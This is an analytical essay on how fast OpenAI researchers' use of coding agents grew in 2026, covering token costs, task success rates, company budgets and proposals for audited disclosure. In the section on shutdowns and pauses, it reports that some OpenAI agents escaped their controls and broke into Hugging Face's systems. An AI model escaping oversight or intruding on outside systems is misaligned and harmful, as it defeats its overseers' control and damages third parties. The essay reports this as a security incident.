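The usual limit on parallel work is the researcher's attention. Suppose an agent works alone for T minutes and then needs h minutes of a person's time, to read the result and give the next instruction. One person can keep

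N = 1 + T ÷ h

agents busy. With five-minute check-ins, a researcher can keep three agents going if each works alone for ten minutes, or 13 if each works alone for an hour. Subagents add to the total without adding check-ins. If three agents each have three subagents running, 12 are at work and the researcher still deals with only three.

This is optimistic, because an hour of an agent's work usually takes longer to check than ten minutes of it. If h grows as fast as T, the researcher gains nothing. People also still have to step in partway through. In OpenAI's data, they did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

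Coding agents could work on tasks in parallel before 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, the launch announcement from May 2025, advertised an agent that could work on many tasks at once, each in its own isolated environment. Since then, people have become able to leave agents alone for longer. In July 2026, One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* gave the example of Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, working unattended for nine hours on software projects that would have taken a team well over a week.

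OpenAI has also begun to train models to work in teams. Its researcher Noam Brown has said in interviews that some training now puts a model among other agents, gives it tools to message them and encourages them to reach goals together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* compares this with letting a model reason for longer before it answers, since both use more computing to get better results. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

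Dividing a job among subagents can use fewer tokens. The 200-step session in the earlier example used 40.2 million input tokens, but four subagents working for 50 steps each would use only 10.2 million in total. In practice, they would each need some of the same background, which would reduce the saving. But the four can also finish in about a quarter of the time, so subagents raise daily use mainly by letting researchers fit more work into a day. Use rises further if a researcher has many agents attempt the same problem and keeps only the best answer.

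### A wider range of work

To find out what its researchers' agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens using a list of tasks that Epoch AI published in June. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to be much help for AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

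Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, models' behaviour, deployment and outside work |
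| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, includes monitoring runs, which means watching training and evaluation in progress and correcting problems. Epoch's staff also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). They called the ratings subjective and the list a first attempt. They warned that a list based on how people work now could miss important activities if AI systems come to do research differently.

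One use they suggested for the list was classifying a company's internal logs, and OpenAI did this within three months. OpenAI found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent work in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output tokens.

The shift toward using agents for technical help also shows up outside the token logs. Finance.ua reported that daily requests for internal technical support had more than halved since January. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken on those requests. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be asking agents questions they used to ask colleagues.

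Monitoring also suits agents because a training run can last all night, and an agent can keep checking it while everyone sleeps. This adds many hours of agent running time and takes very little of anyone's attention. Each researcher was also running more experiments, so there was more to monitor.

But new kinds of work can explain only a small part of the total increase. If code fell from 80% of tokens to 40% while total tokens grew 100-fold, code alone would still have grown 50-fold, and the wider range of work would account for only the remaining factor of two. OpenAI did not give the shares in its text, but new kinds of work could be the main cause only if code's share fell enormously.

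Longer tasks probably matter more. OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. In a separate report on business customers, OpenAI noted that agents typically produce more output than chatbots because their tasks are longer and have more steps. Input grows faster than output, roughly quadrupling when the number of steps doubles.

Token counts are a poor measure of a task's importance. An agent that watches a run overnight may process millions of tokens and find nothing wrong, while a decision to cancel a project can be written in one sentence. Planning could therefore account for a tiny fraction of tokens even if researchers often consulted agents about it. OpenAI also says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which suggests that researchers rely on their own judgement for planning.

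### Did GPT-6 Astra cause the late-July jump?

Parallel work and longer tasks both require models that can work reliably without supervision, so a new model could raise use suddenly. Willison's (2026) "best guess" was that a new model caused the sharp rise in late July. He suspected that employees had gained access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this. It wrote in an article about early customers that it rolled Astra out to its own staff "weeks before launch". The launch was on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first. "Weeks before launch" could mean late July, five or six weeks earlier, but it could also mean mid-August, which would be too late to have started the climb.

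OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, gives a reason to favour the later date. After the July security incident, OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. A small trial could hardly have changed the median, so for Willison's guess to be entirely right, OpenAI would have had to give many researchers access within days of tightening its controls, or let them keep access they already had. Either is possible, since the system card gives no dates.

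The preceding model, GPT-5.6, doesn't fit the timing well either. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPT 6 Astra*, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family a little under two months before Astra, which means early July, when median use was flat. If staff got GPT-5.6 before the public did, it arrived during the plateau and had no immediate effect on the median. It could still have had a delayed effect, because people need time to learn what they can hand over to a new model.

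Astra's higher price could make its effect on use look larger than it was. Tom's Hardware gives Astra's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about 2.5 times the promotional rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the median researcher had moved all work from Sol to Astra, and OpenAI had valued that work at those prices, $162 of daily use would have become $405 with no extra tokens. Reaching $600 would then have taken only about 50% more tokens. But agents' running time also rose steeply over the summer, so price can't explain the whole increase.

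A better model can also reduce use by finishing tasks sooner. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Unless researchers give a faster model more or longer tasks, their agents' running time falls.

Astra is a more convincing explanation for the rise in September. The model was on sale by then, the period of restricted use was over, and the median rose 2.5-fold from mid-August. Astra may also have contributed to the late-July climb, but the public evidence doesn't show that it started that climb. A breakdown of agent use by model would settle the matter, but OpenAI's September report does not include one.

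### Shutdowns and pauses

OpenAI interrupted its own research several times while use was growing. In July, some of its agents escaped their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The main events fit together as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Median use per day |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | Release of the GPT-5.6 family | Flat at $150–165 |
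| 20 July | Temporary shutdown of a training service, then new restrictions | Steep climb begins late in the month |
| 7 August | Extra security rules for Astra | Still climbing |
| Mid-August | No major change | Over $600 |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | $1,500 for the month |
| 20 September–1 October | Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | Included in the monthly figures |
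| October | Training resumes | $2,400 for the month |

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, fell sharply. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

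On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell another 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

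Median agent use did not visibly drop after either restriction. The steep climb began within days of the July shutdown, which may have contributed to it. Teams had to rebuild their workflows for the new environment, which meant writing a lot of infrastructure code, and coding agents were already doing plenty of that. Researchers who couldn't train models may also have turned to other work that agents could help with. OpenAI said that researchers found other uses for the computing freed up from restricted work, but it did not say whether any of it went to running coding agents. Weekly token counts by type of task would help test whether the shutdown contributed, because a burst of infrastructure code in late July would support that explanation.

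The effect of the September pause is harder to check, because the pause covered the last 11 days of the month and the first day of October. Suppose the published $1,500 is an average over September's days. If use halved during the pause, it was about $1,840 a day before it, and growth from that level to October's $2,400 was only 31%. If use instead rose by half during the pause, because researchers with nothing to train gave their agents other work, growth from the pre-pause level was 89%. The monthly figures are consistent with either case, and also with the pause having made no difference.

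The pause may have affected heavy users more. A temporary dip in late September would explain why growth at the 90th percentile was slow into September and fast into October. But TechRadar's figures for the median show the opposite pattern, with slower growth in October, so any dip must have been concentrated among heavy users. That is plausible if they were running the largest training experiments, but OpenAI has not said who its heavy users are.

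### Budgets and encouragement

Some companies have rewarded staff for using more tokens or limited how many they can use. OpenAI has not published any such target or limit for its researchers. ITPro thought the company seemed willing to pay for heavy use, and OpenAI did cover Steinberger's $1.3 million bill. But this was a single bill for work on an open-source project, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical researcher may use without asking.

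OpenAI has announced its automated research intern, and its official goal is now to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Staff working towards that goal have good reason to try agents on everything, whether or not a manager tells them to. Researchers may therefore give agents some jobs partly to see whether the agents can do them.

Researchers also appear to use the agents because they want to. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Nobody had to make the trade, so respondents may have overstated what they would give up. Still, people who used agents only to meet a quota would be unlikely to value them so highly.

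## Is use growing as fast elsewhere, and can outsiders check the figures?

Few people can use agents as freely as OpenAI's researchers. In a June 2026 study comparing OpenAI's staff with its customers, Johnston and colleagues noted that staff face no limit on how much AI they use. Training sessions and advice from colleagues also helped Codex spread between departments. Data from OpenAI is therefore useful for seeing how far agent use can go, but it is a poor guide to how fast use is growing in general.

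### Colleagues and customers

The study covers OpenAI's workers, organisational users (people on Business and Enterprise plans) and individual users on plans from free to Pro. To protect privacy, the team sorted requests with automated classifiers instead of having people read them. One classifier labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use. Users counted as developers if software development was their most frequent label over 30 days. The team tested the labels on a small sample of OpenAI employees whose job titles it knew. More than 90% of engineers were classified as developers, and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

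Another classifier estimated how long an experienced person would need for each task. It covered only 0.1% of the individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. In December 2025, 2.1% of users in the sample made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work, and by May the share was 25.6%. OpenAI called these thresholds "directional rather than exact". Counts of tokens, users and running time need no judgement about content, so they are a sounder basis for comparing growth:

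| Group | Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research | Median output tokens | November–June | 56-fold | 1.2 |
| OpenAI customer support | Median output tokens | November–June | 32-fold | 1.4 |
| OpenAI engineering | Median output tokens | November–June | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| OpenAI legal | Median output tokens | November–June | 13-fold | 1.9 |
| All Codex users | Weekly active users | January–June | Over 5-fold | Under 2.2 |
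| OpenAI's heaviest users | Daily running time | April–June | 88% | 2.3 |
| Heaviest individual customers | Daily running time | April–June | About 50% | 3.7 |
| Heaviest organisational customers | Daily running time | April–June | About 25% | 6.6 |

Researchers' use grew fastest, but even OpenAI's lawyers doubled theirs in less than two months. Some of this growth came from a one-time switch from chatbots to agents. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from close to zero in January to about 20% in early April and about 75% a month later. Researchers had less switching left to do by the summer, but OpenAI reported in September that their use was still growing faster than other teams'.

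Running times offer the closest comparison between OpenAI and its customers. The heaviest users here are those at the 99th percentile of people active on a given day. Johnston and colleagues give exact dates for the rise within OpenAI, 7 April to 11 June, and the customers' doubling times assume the same nine weeks. On that assumption, use by the heaviest customers grew between a third and two-thirds as fast as use by OpenAI's heaviest users. Even within OpenAI, the heaviest users' running time did not double every month that spring, although running time grew faster in percentage terms among people lower in the ranking.

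A far smaller share of OpenAI's customers than of its staff had started using agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that nearly 98% of staff used Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of active organisational users and fewer than 1% of active individual users used Codex over 28 days.

Some growth figures are much higher for customers than for OpenAI. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among organisational users, but only 12-fold inside OpenAI. The starting points explain most of the difference. If one individual user in 20,000 had been a non-developer on Codex in August, a 137-fold rise would have brought the share to only 0.7%. If 40% of a workforce already used Codex, the number of users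 could grow at most 2.5-fold unless the company hired more people. Growth in the dollar figures for OpenAI's researchers calls for the same caution, because their median was near zero in February.

The median is a poor measure of Codex use outside OpenAI. Only 17.3% of organisational users use Codex, so median use is zero and has no doubling time. Averages are also confusing, because a minority of heavy users generated most of the tokens. The average engineer at a customer organisation produced 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex rather than ChatGPT, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the engineers' combined total.

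### Companies that pay the bill

Uber pushed its engineers to use coding agents and ranked teams on a leaderboard by how much they used AI tools. It had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools after four months, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. If Uber had planned to spend the same amount each month, it spent on average three times as fast as planned. That doesn't show how fast use was growing, because the budget would have run out in four months whether spending held steady at triple the planned rate or started at 80% of that rate and doubled every month.

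Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June that Uber had since capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's median researcher would have reached that cap in two and a half days in August and in less than one day in October.

Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, had trouble connecting the spending to better products for customers and said that the "link is not there yet". By August, the company was more confident. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. Uber had improved its caching, changed the default model and shown engineers what their use cost per hour. But Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing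 than before, as Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*.

The consulting firm Accenture also changed course. In February, *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that senior staff who did not use AI would miss out on promotion. Later, 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* described leaked audio of a meeting about "soaring token spend". Justice Kwak, Accenture's agent strategy lead, said that internal data showed non-engineers driving token use. One trivial use was converting PDFs to presentation slides. ITPro reported that Accenture wanted to limit unnecessary use but keep its engineers well supplied. The meeting also covered client companies' bills. Tom's Hardware noted that staff had little way to predict what a task would cost or whether it was worth doing with AI.

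These limits slowed some companies' spending, but the market as a whole kept growing. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that companies' token use grew 450% in the year to December 2025 while the cost of tokens halved. Spending therefore rose 2.75-fold, doubling about every eight months. An index of token spending grew at a similar rate, doubling between late 2025 and August 2026. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in May that monthly token use across its AI products had risen sevenfold in a year, which is a doubling every 4.3 months. These rates are all much slower than monthly doubling, but none of the figures covers coding agents alone, whose use may be growing faster.

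### Tokenmaxxing

Tokenmaxxing means using tokens because an employer rewards token use itself. Gizmodo described how leaderboards at Meta and Amazon encouraged people to give AI menial tasks they could have done themselves, just to use more tokens. Both companies have reportedly removed those leaderboards. Formal targets can have a similar effect. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025.

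With such rewards, more use no longer implies more useful work. An engineer who has an agent rewrite one report five times may rise as far up the leaderboard as a colleague whose agent fixes five bugs. Rewards can also distort a growth rate. If a company introduces a leaderboard in July and use jumps, a breakpoint fit will show faster growth from July, even if the agents are no better and the work is no more important.

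Even without such rewards, unlimited use at OpenAI can cause a milder form of the same problem, because a researcher who pays nothing for tokens has little reason to pick the cheaper of two ways to do a job. OpenAI's staff also know that the company has made daily use one of its main published signs of progress. A company with a tight cap probably gets more value per dollar of tokens than OpenAI does, because its employees have to choose which tasks to spend them on.

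### What rival laboratories disclose

The most useful comparison would be with other frontier AI companies. But neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published figures on its researchers' agent use over time, in tokens, dollars or running hours, that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's.

Anthropic has mostly published figures on output. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That amount had been flat before it began to rise in 2025, so it doubled about every five or six months. Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The amount of code is also a poor guide to how many tokens the agents used.

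Anthropic does have records of use, and Anthropic (2025) analysed internal Claude Code data in a study of its own workplace that also surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. The company has also let METR examine evidence on its pace of research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam complained that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's public report, and called this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

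Google's best-known figure is the share of its new code that AI generates, which The Decoder gives as 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%. The amount of AI-generated code may have grown much more than its share. If people kept writing the same amount of code, the rise from 25% to 75% would require nine times as much AI-generated code, and a further rise to 90% would require three times as much as at 75%. If AI-generated code instead replaced code that people used to write, the growth would be smaller. The percentages alone don't show which of these happened.

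Google also keeps records that it could publish. The Decoder reported that the company tracks use of its internal coding tool, Jetski, and ranks teams by that use. On agents in research, Google has released only a chart of their success on tasks over a single period and some general descriptions. *Indians involved in solving world's toughest problems* (Abrar, 2026) quotes a Google executive on agents that look for gaps in Gemini's abilities, curate data and check improvements. In November, Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited faster development partly to AI systems that help build later ones (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*).

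OpenAI's growth could therefore be typical of leading laboratories or exceptional. Companies that disclose figures voluntarily also choose when to disclose them, and a company whose agent use was flat would have little reason to announce it.

### Checking OpenAI's figures

The Next Web stressed that every number in the June study came from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Two of the academics on the study, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. OpenAI also uses the figures in its marketing, citing its researchers' agent running time in a post about what customers gain by spending more on AI.

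Selective reporting is a more realistic worry than false numbers, because OpenAI decides which measures to publish and how to define them. For example, it changed the unit for running time between August and October, and it published median use as a chart without the underlying numbers.

Outsiders can check some of this without OpenAI's help. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex's code repository and used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days included more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Anyone can repeat the analysis because the repository is public. But Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, and they cannot confirm a dollar figure for researchers whose work is private.

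A company can also give outsiders access without publishing its data. Anthropic ran a pilot that let three research institutions design their own studies of Claude use. METR's study used about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, and groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied a similar number of chatbot conversations. Anthropic reviewed the studies' settings before running them and included only customers on consumer plans. The same arrangement could work for studying a laboratory's own staff, although the company would still control which records outsiders could query.

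### Should the law require reporting?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint from June, proposes a US law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement. They could redact trade secrets and security details. They would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, and CAISI-certified assessors would check them. The blueprint leaves the choice of methods to CAISI and does not propose making agent use a required measure. OpenAI repeated its call for mandatory national rules in September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also argued for them in a post that Fortune covered alongside the research figures.

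The main argument for compulsory reporting is that governments currently can't see how far AI is speeding up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates benchmarks from signs of automation inside AI companies. Outsiders can run many benchmarks, but they need the companies' cooperation to see the internal signs. OpenAI adds that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition between developers and make it harder to tell when more safeguards are necessary. Naam wants companies to compete over who discloses most, but any company could opt out. A legal duty would remove that option and stop companies from dropping a measure once its numbers became awkward.

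Critics of the blueprint object mainly to its design. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that it presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and leaves out what has to come first, such as making companies' reports comparable. If one company counts support staff as researchers and another does not, a law that makes both publish a median produces two numbers that can't be compared. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a rival plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the regulator set the standards and the government provide independent assurance that companies meet them. ARI objects that companies that define safety on their own terms have no real standards.

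In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares AI companies' disclosures with financial statements. If the law made Walmart publish its income but nobody audited the accounts, investors would have little reason to believe the number. On this view, requiring companies to publish achieves little unless somebody checks what they report. OpenAI's blueprint includes checks, but thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a comment that it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation finds a model too dangerous to release.

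Reporting could also make the figures less reliable. If high agent use brought stricter oversight, a company would have a reason to undercount it, for instance by moving work to tools outside the definition. At present OpenAI has the opposite incentive, because high use helps to sell Codex. Detailed records of agent use could also expose trade secrets by revealing what a laboratory is working on. These two problems are reasons to give the full records to an auditor and publish only totals.

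### What an auditor would need

To verify the monthly doubling, an auditor would need daily token counts for each researcher, identified by pseudonym and split by model, service speed and token type. The auditor would also need the prices OpenAI applied, including any it assigned to unreleased models. The auditor could then recalculate the median at fixed prices and see how much of its growth came from greater use.

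The median can change a lot depending on who is counted. If use among researchers follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithms form a bell curve), August's gap between the median and the 90th percentile implies a very wide spread. Leaving out the fifth of researchers who used agents least would then raise the median by about 60%, roughly as much as it grew from September to October. An auditor would therefore need to see who joined, left or changed category each month, and whether people with no use stayed in the count. The June study's token medians included only people who had been active in the previous 28 days.

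A dated record of which tools OpenAI logged would show whether any jump in measured use came from more complete logging. Internal targets, leaderboards and bonus rules would show whether staff had a reason to inflate their use.

The auditor would also need evidence besides the usage logs. Processing tokens takes time on particular chips, so the chip use recorded by the data centre should rise and fall with the token counts, after allowing for changes in models and efficiency. If the logs showed use doubling while the chips that serve researchers' agents did no more work, OpenAI would have to explain why.

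## How much useful work do the agents do?

Even a fully audited token count would measure only how much the agents ran. The best evidence of what they got done comes from OpenAI, which has calculated success rates for tasks its own researchers assigned.

### Success rates on real tasks

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to grade its researchers' agent sessions. The classifier can take several steps to investigate a session. It estimates how long a person would have needed for the task, as a proxy for difficulty, and looks for evidence of how the task turned out. In its September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The report's chart of success over time also omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

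In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks had no clear outcome, and OpenAI left them out in November too. The true success rate in October would then be 35% if those tasks all failed and 60% if they all succeeded. Failures seem more likely to go unrecorded, because a researcher who gives up on an agent can close the session. The classifier may also miss mistakes. TechRadar noted that work that looks finished can contain errors that take a person a long time to correct.

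Agents succeed more often when a researcher helps. In the September figures, a task counted as a success even if someone had intervened, which happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If both reports define success in the same way, and 13% of these tasks succeeded without help in March, at least 26% succeeded with or without help. OpenAI's September report doesn't define an intervention, which could be anything from a one-line correction to an afternoon of debugging.

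OpenAI defines its "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail most of the time when it works alone. In October, agents working alone failed on about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person between half a day and a full day.

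Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and iXBT, and mixes broad categories with narrower ones:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
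| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The 79% for monitoring may overstate how well the agents do. If three runs in four have no problems, an agent that always reports no problems will be right 75% of the time. The share of real faults the agents caught would be a more useful measure. Code for serving models is much harder to get right, since it has to be both correct and fast, and a person can spend hours on a fault that affects only some requests.

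### A changing mix of tasks

OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae reported. The overall success rate is

R = Σᵢ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of tasks of kind i, and rᵢ is the success rate for that kind. R can rise even if no rᵢ does. If researchers switched one task in ten from writing inference code to monitoring runs, R would rise by 5.4 percentage points with the same agents.

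A switch between those two kinds would have to involve 43% of all tasks to produce the whole 23-point rise for two-to-four-hour tasks, which is hard to believe. But a smaller shift is likely. OpenAI's token data show that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August. If they went from 10% to 35% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents succeeded at 75% of them and 35% of everything else, the overall success rate would rise by ten points, a little under half of the actual increase.

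Delegation can also push the rate down. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give vaguer instructions or hand over problems they would once have kept for themselves. Such a task can take a person the same three hours and still be harder for an agent, so agents could improve a good deal without the measured rate changing. OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were delegating higher-level work more often. The two effects work against each other, and the overall rates don't show which is larger.

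OpenAI could separate them by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of work and calculating R with March's shares for every month. This would remove the effect of shifts between kinds of work, but not of shifts within each kind. To remove that too, OpenAI could save a few hundred real tasks and give them to every new model.

### Code, experiments and help requests

Counts of output don't need a classifier, but they are harder to interpret. Each active contributor now ships several times as much code as before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. That could mean contributors finish several times as many improvements. It could also mean that agents write 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100, or that people now write throwaway scripts for jobs they used to do by hand.

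Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI pointed out that this growth is correlated with greater use of Codex, but also that its available computing power had grown significantly. The correlation alone is weak evidence that Codex caused the growth, because two things that rise over the same period will be correlated even if neither causes the other. If computing power per researcher doubled and experiments stayed the same size, researchers could run twice as many without help from agents.

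The record number of experiments came, oddly, just after the summer's security restrictions. Researchers may have switched to smaller experiments or to other models. A ten-minute experiment and a week-long one may each count as one, so the record doesn't necessarily mean that researchers did more research than ever.

Finance.ua reported that daily requests for help have fallen by more than half since January. This is more convincing evidence, because people have no reason to stop asking colleagues until something else answers their questions. The agents' success rates are roughly consistent with the fall. If researchers took every question to an agent first, and asked a colleague only when the agent failed, a 72% success rate would cut requests by 72%. The actual fall could be smaller than that because researchers who run more experiments have more questions, or because some still ask a person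 first.

However, OpenAI counted only the posts that start conversations in one of its main help channels. More reliable infrastructure would also reduce requests, though agents may have helped make it more reliable. Fewer requests save time for both the researchers who would have waited for answers and the colleagues who would have written them, and a count of code doesn't measure that time.

### What researchers think of the agents

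In OpenAI's staff survey, respondents said they would trade a median of 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep agents. These answers imply a productivity gain, but its size depends on how much people and computing each contribute to a team's output. If output were proportional to headcount, a team that could do equally well with agents and 40% fewer people would produce 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as much per person.

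Output probably isn't proportional to headcount, because the remaining people would have more computing power each. A simple alternative is

output = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where L is headcount, C is computing power and a is between 0 and 1. If both trades are equally painful, 0.6ᵃ must equal 0.7¹⁻ᵃ, which makes a about 0.41. Either cut then reduces output by 19%, and agents that make up for it raise output by 23%. So the same survey answers fit a gain of 23% or 67%, depending on the assumptions. The two medians may also come from different people.

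OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer the newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. Infobae reported that 27 chose the newest model. Both options include an AI model, so the choice was in effect between an engineer and about two years of AI progress. Even allowing for the small sample, probably more than 80% of similar researchers would make the same choice. The result would be less impressive if the 28 were particularly keen users.

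The preference doesn't mean that one agent does better work than one engineer. A researcher can run sixteen agents at once, at any hour, and can abandon a bad attempt without offending anyone. An engineer is also much easier to share with colleagues. Cost probably had little influence on the answers, because researchers don't pay for either.

Some of the same staff complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to recognise which questions and results are worth pursuing. They also complained of "AI slop", poor work that people have to review closely before building anything larger on it. According to iXBT, researchers still considered themselves better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

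Most of the credit for OpenAI's recent models still goes to people. Infobae reported that researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every main idea they named, though models helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

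For both models, researchers in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. So the change between September and November affected one area, and the evidence for it is a few people's recollections. Credit is also hard to divide after a long conversation, because a researcher may forget whether they or the agent suggested an idea, or think of it as obvious once it has worked. One pretraining specialist claimed to judge ideas better than the agents but was not at all sure that this would last.

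An outside experiment supports the complaint about judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team led from Princeton asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to state each paper's main research questions. The team then gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of API credit to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

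The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviewers found problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something new. They also left more than half of their API budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The experiment predates GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents might do better. Still, the agents could do the engineering but made bad decisions about which results to trust and which ideas to keep, which matches what OpenAI's researchers describe.

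### The work of 41 Codex engineers

Epoch AI collected 7,524 accepted changes to Codex's public code, made by about 500 accounts between April 2025 and June 2026. It then focused on the 41 core contributors, who had permission to edit the repository directly.

Three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read a description of each change and a sample of the code, then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate. If an engineer had worked on a change on several days, Epoch divided the hours equally among those days. It then added up the hours for each contributor-day, meaning one person's work on one day.

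| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

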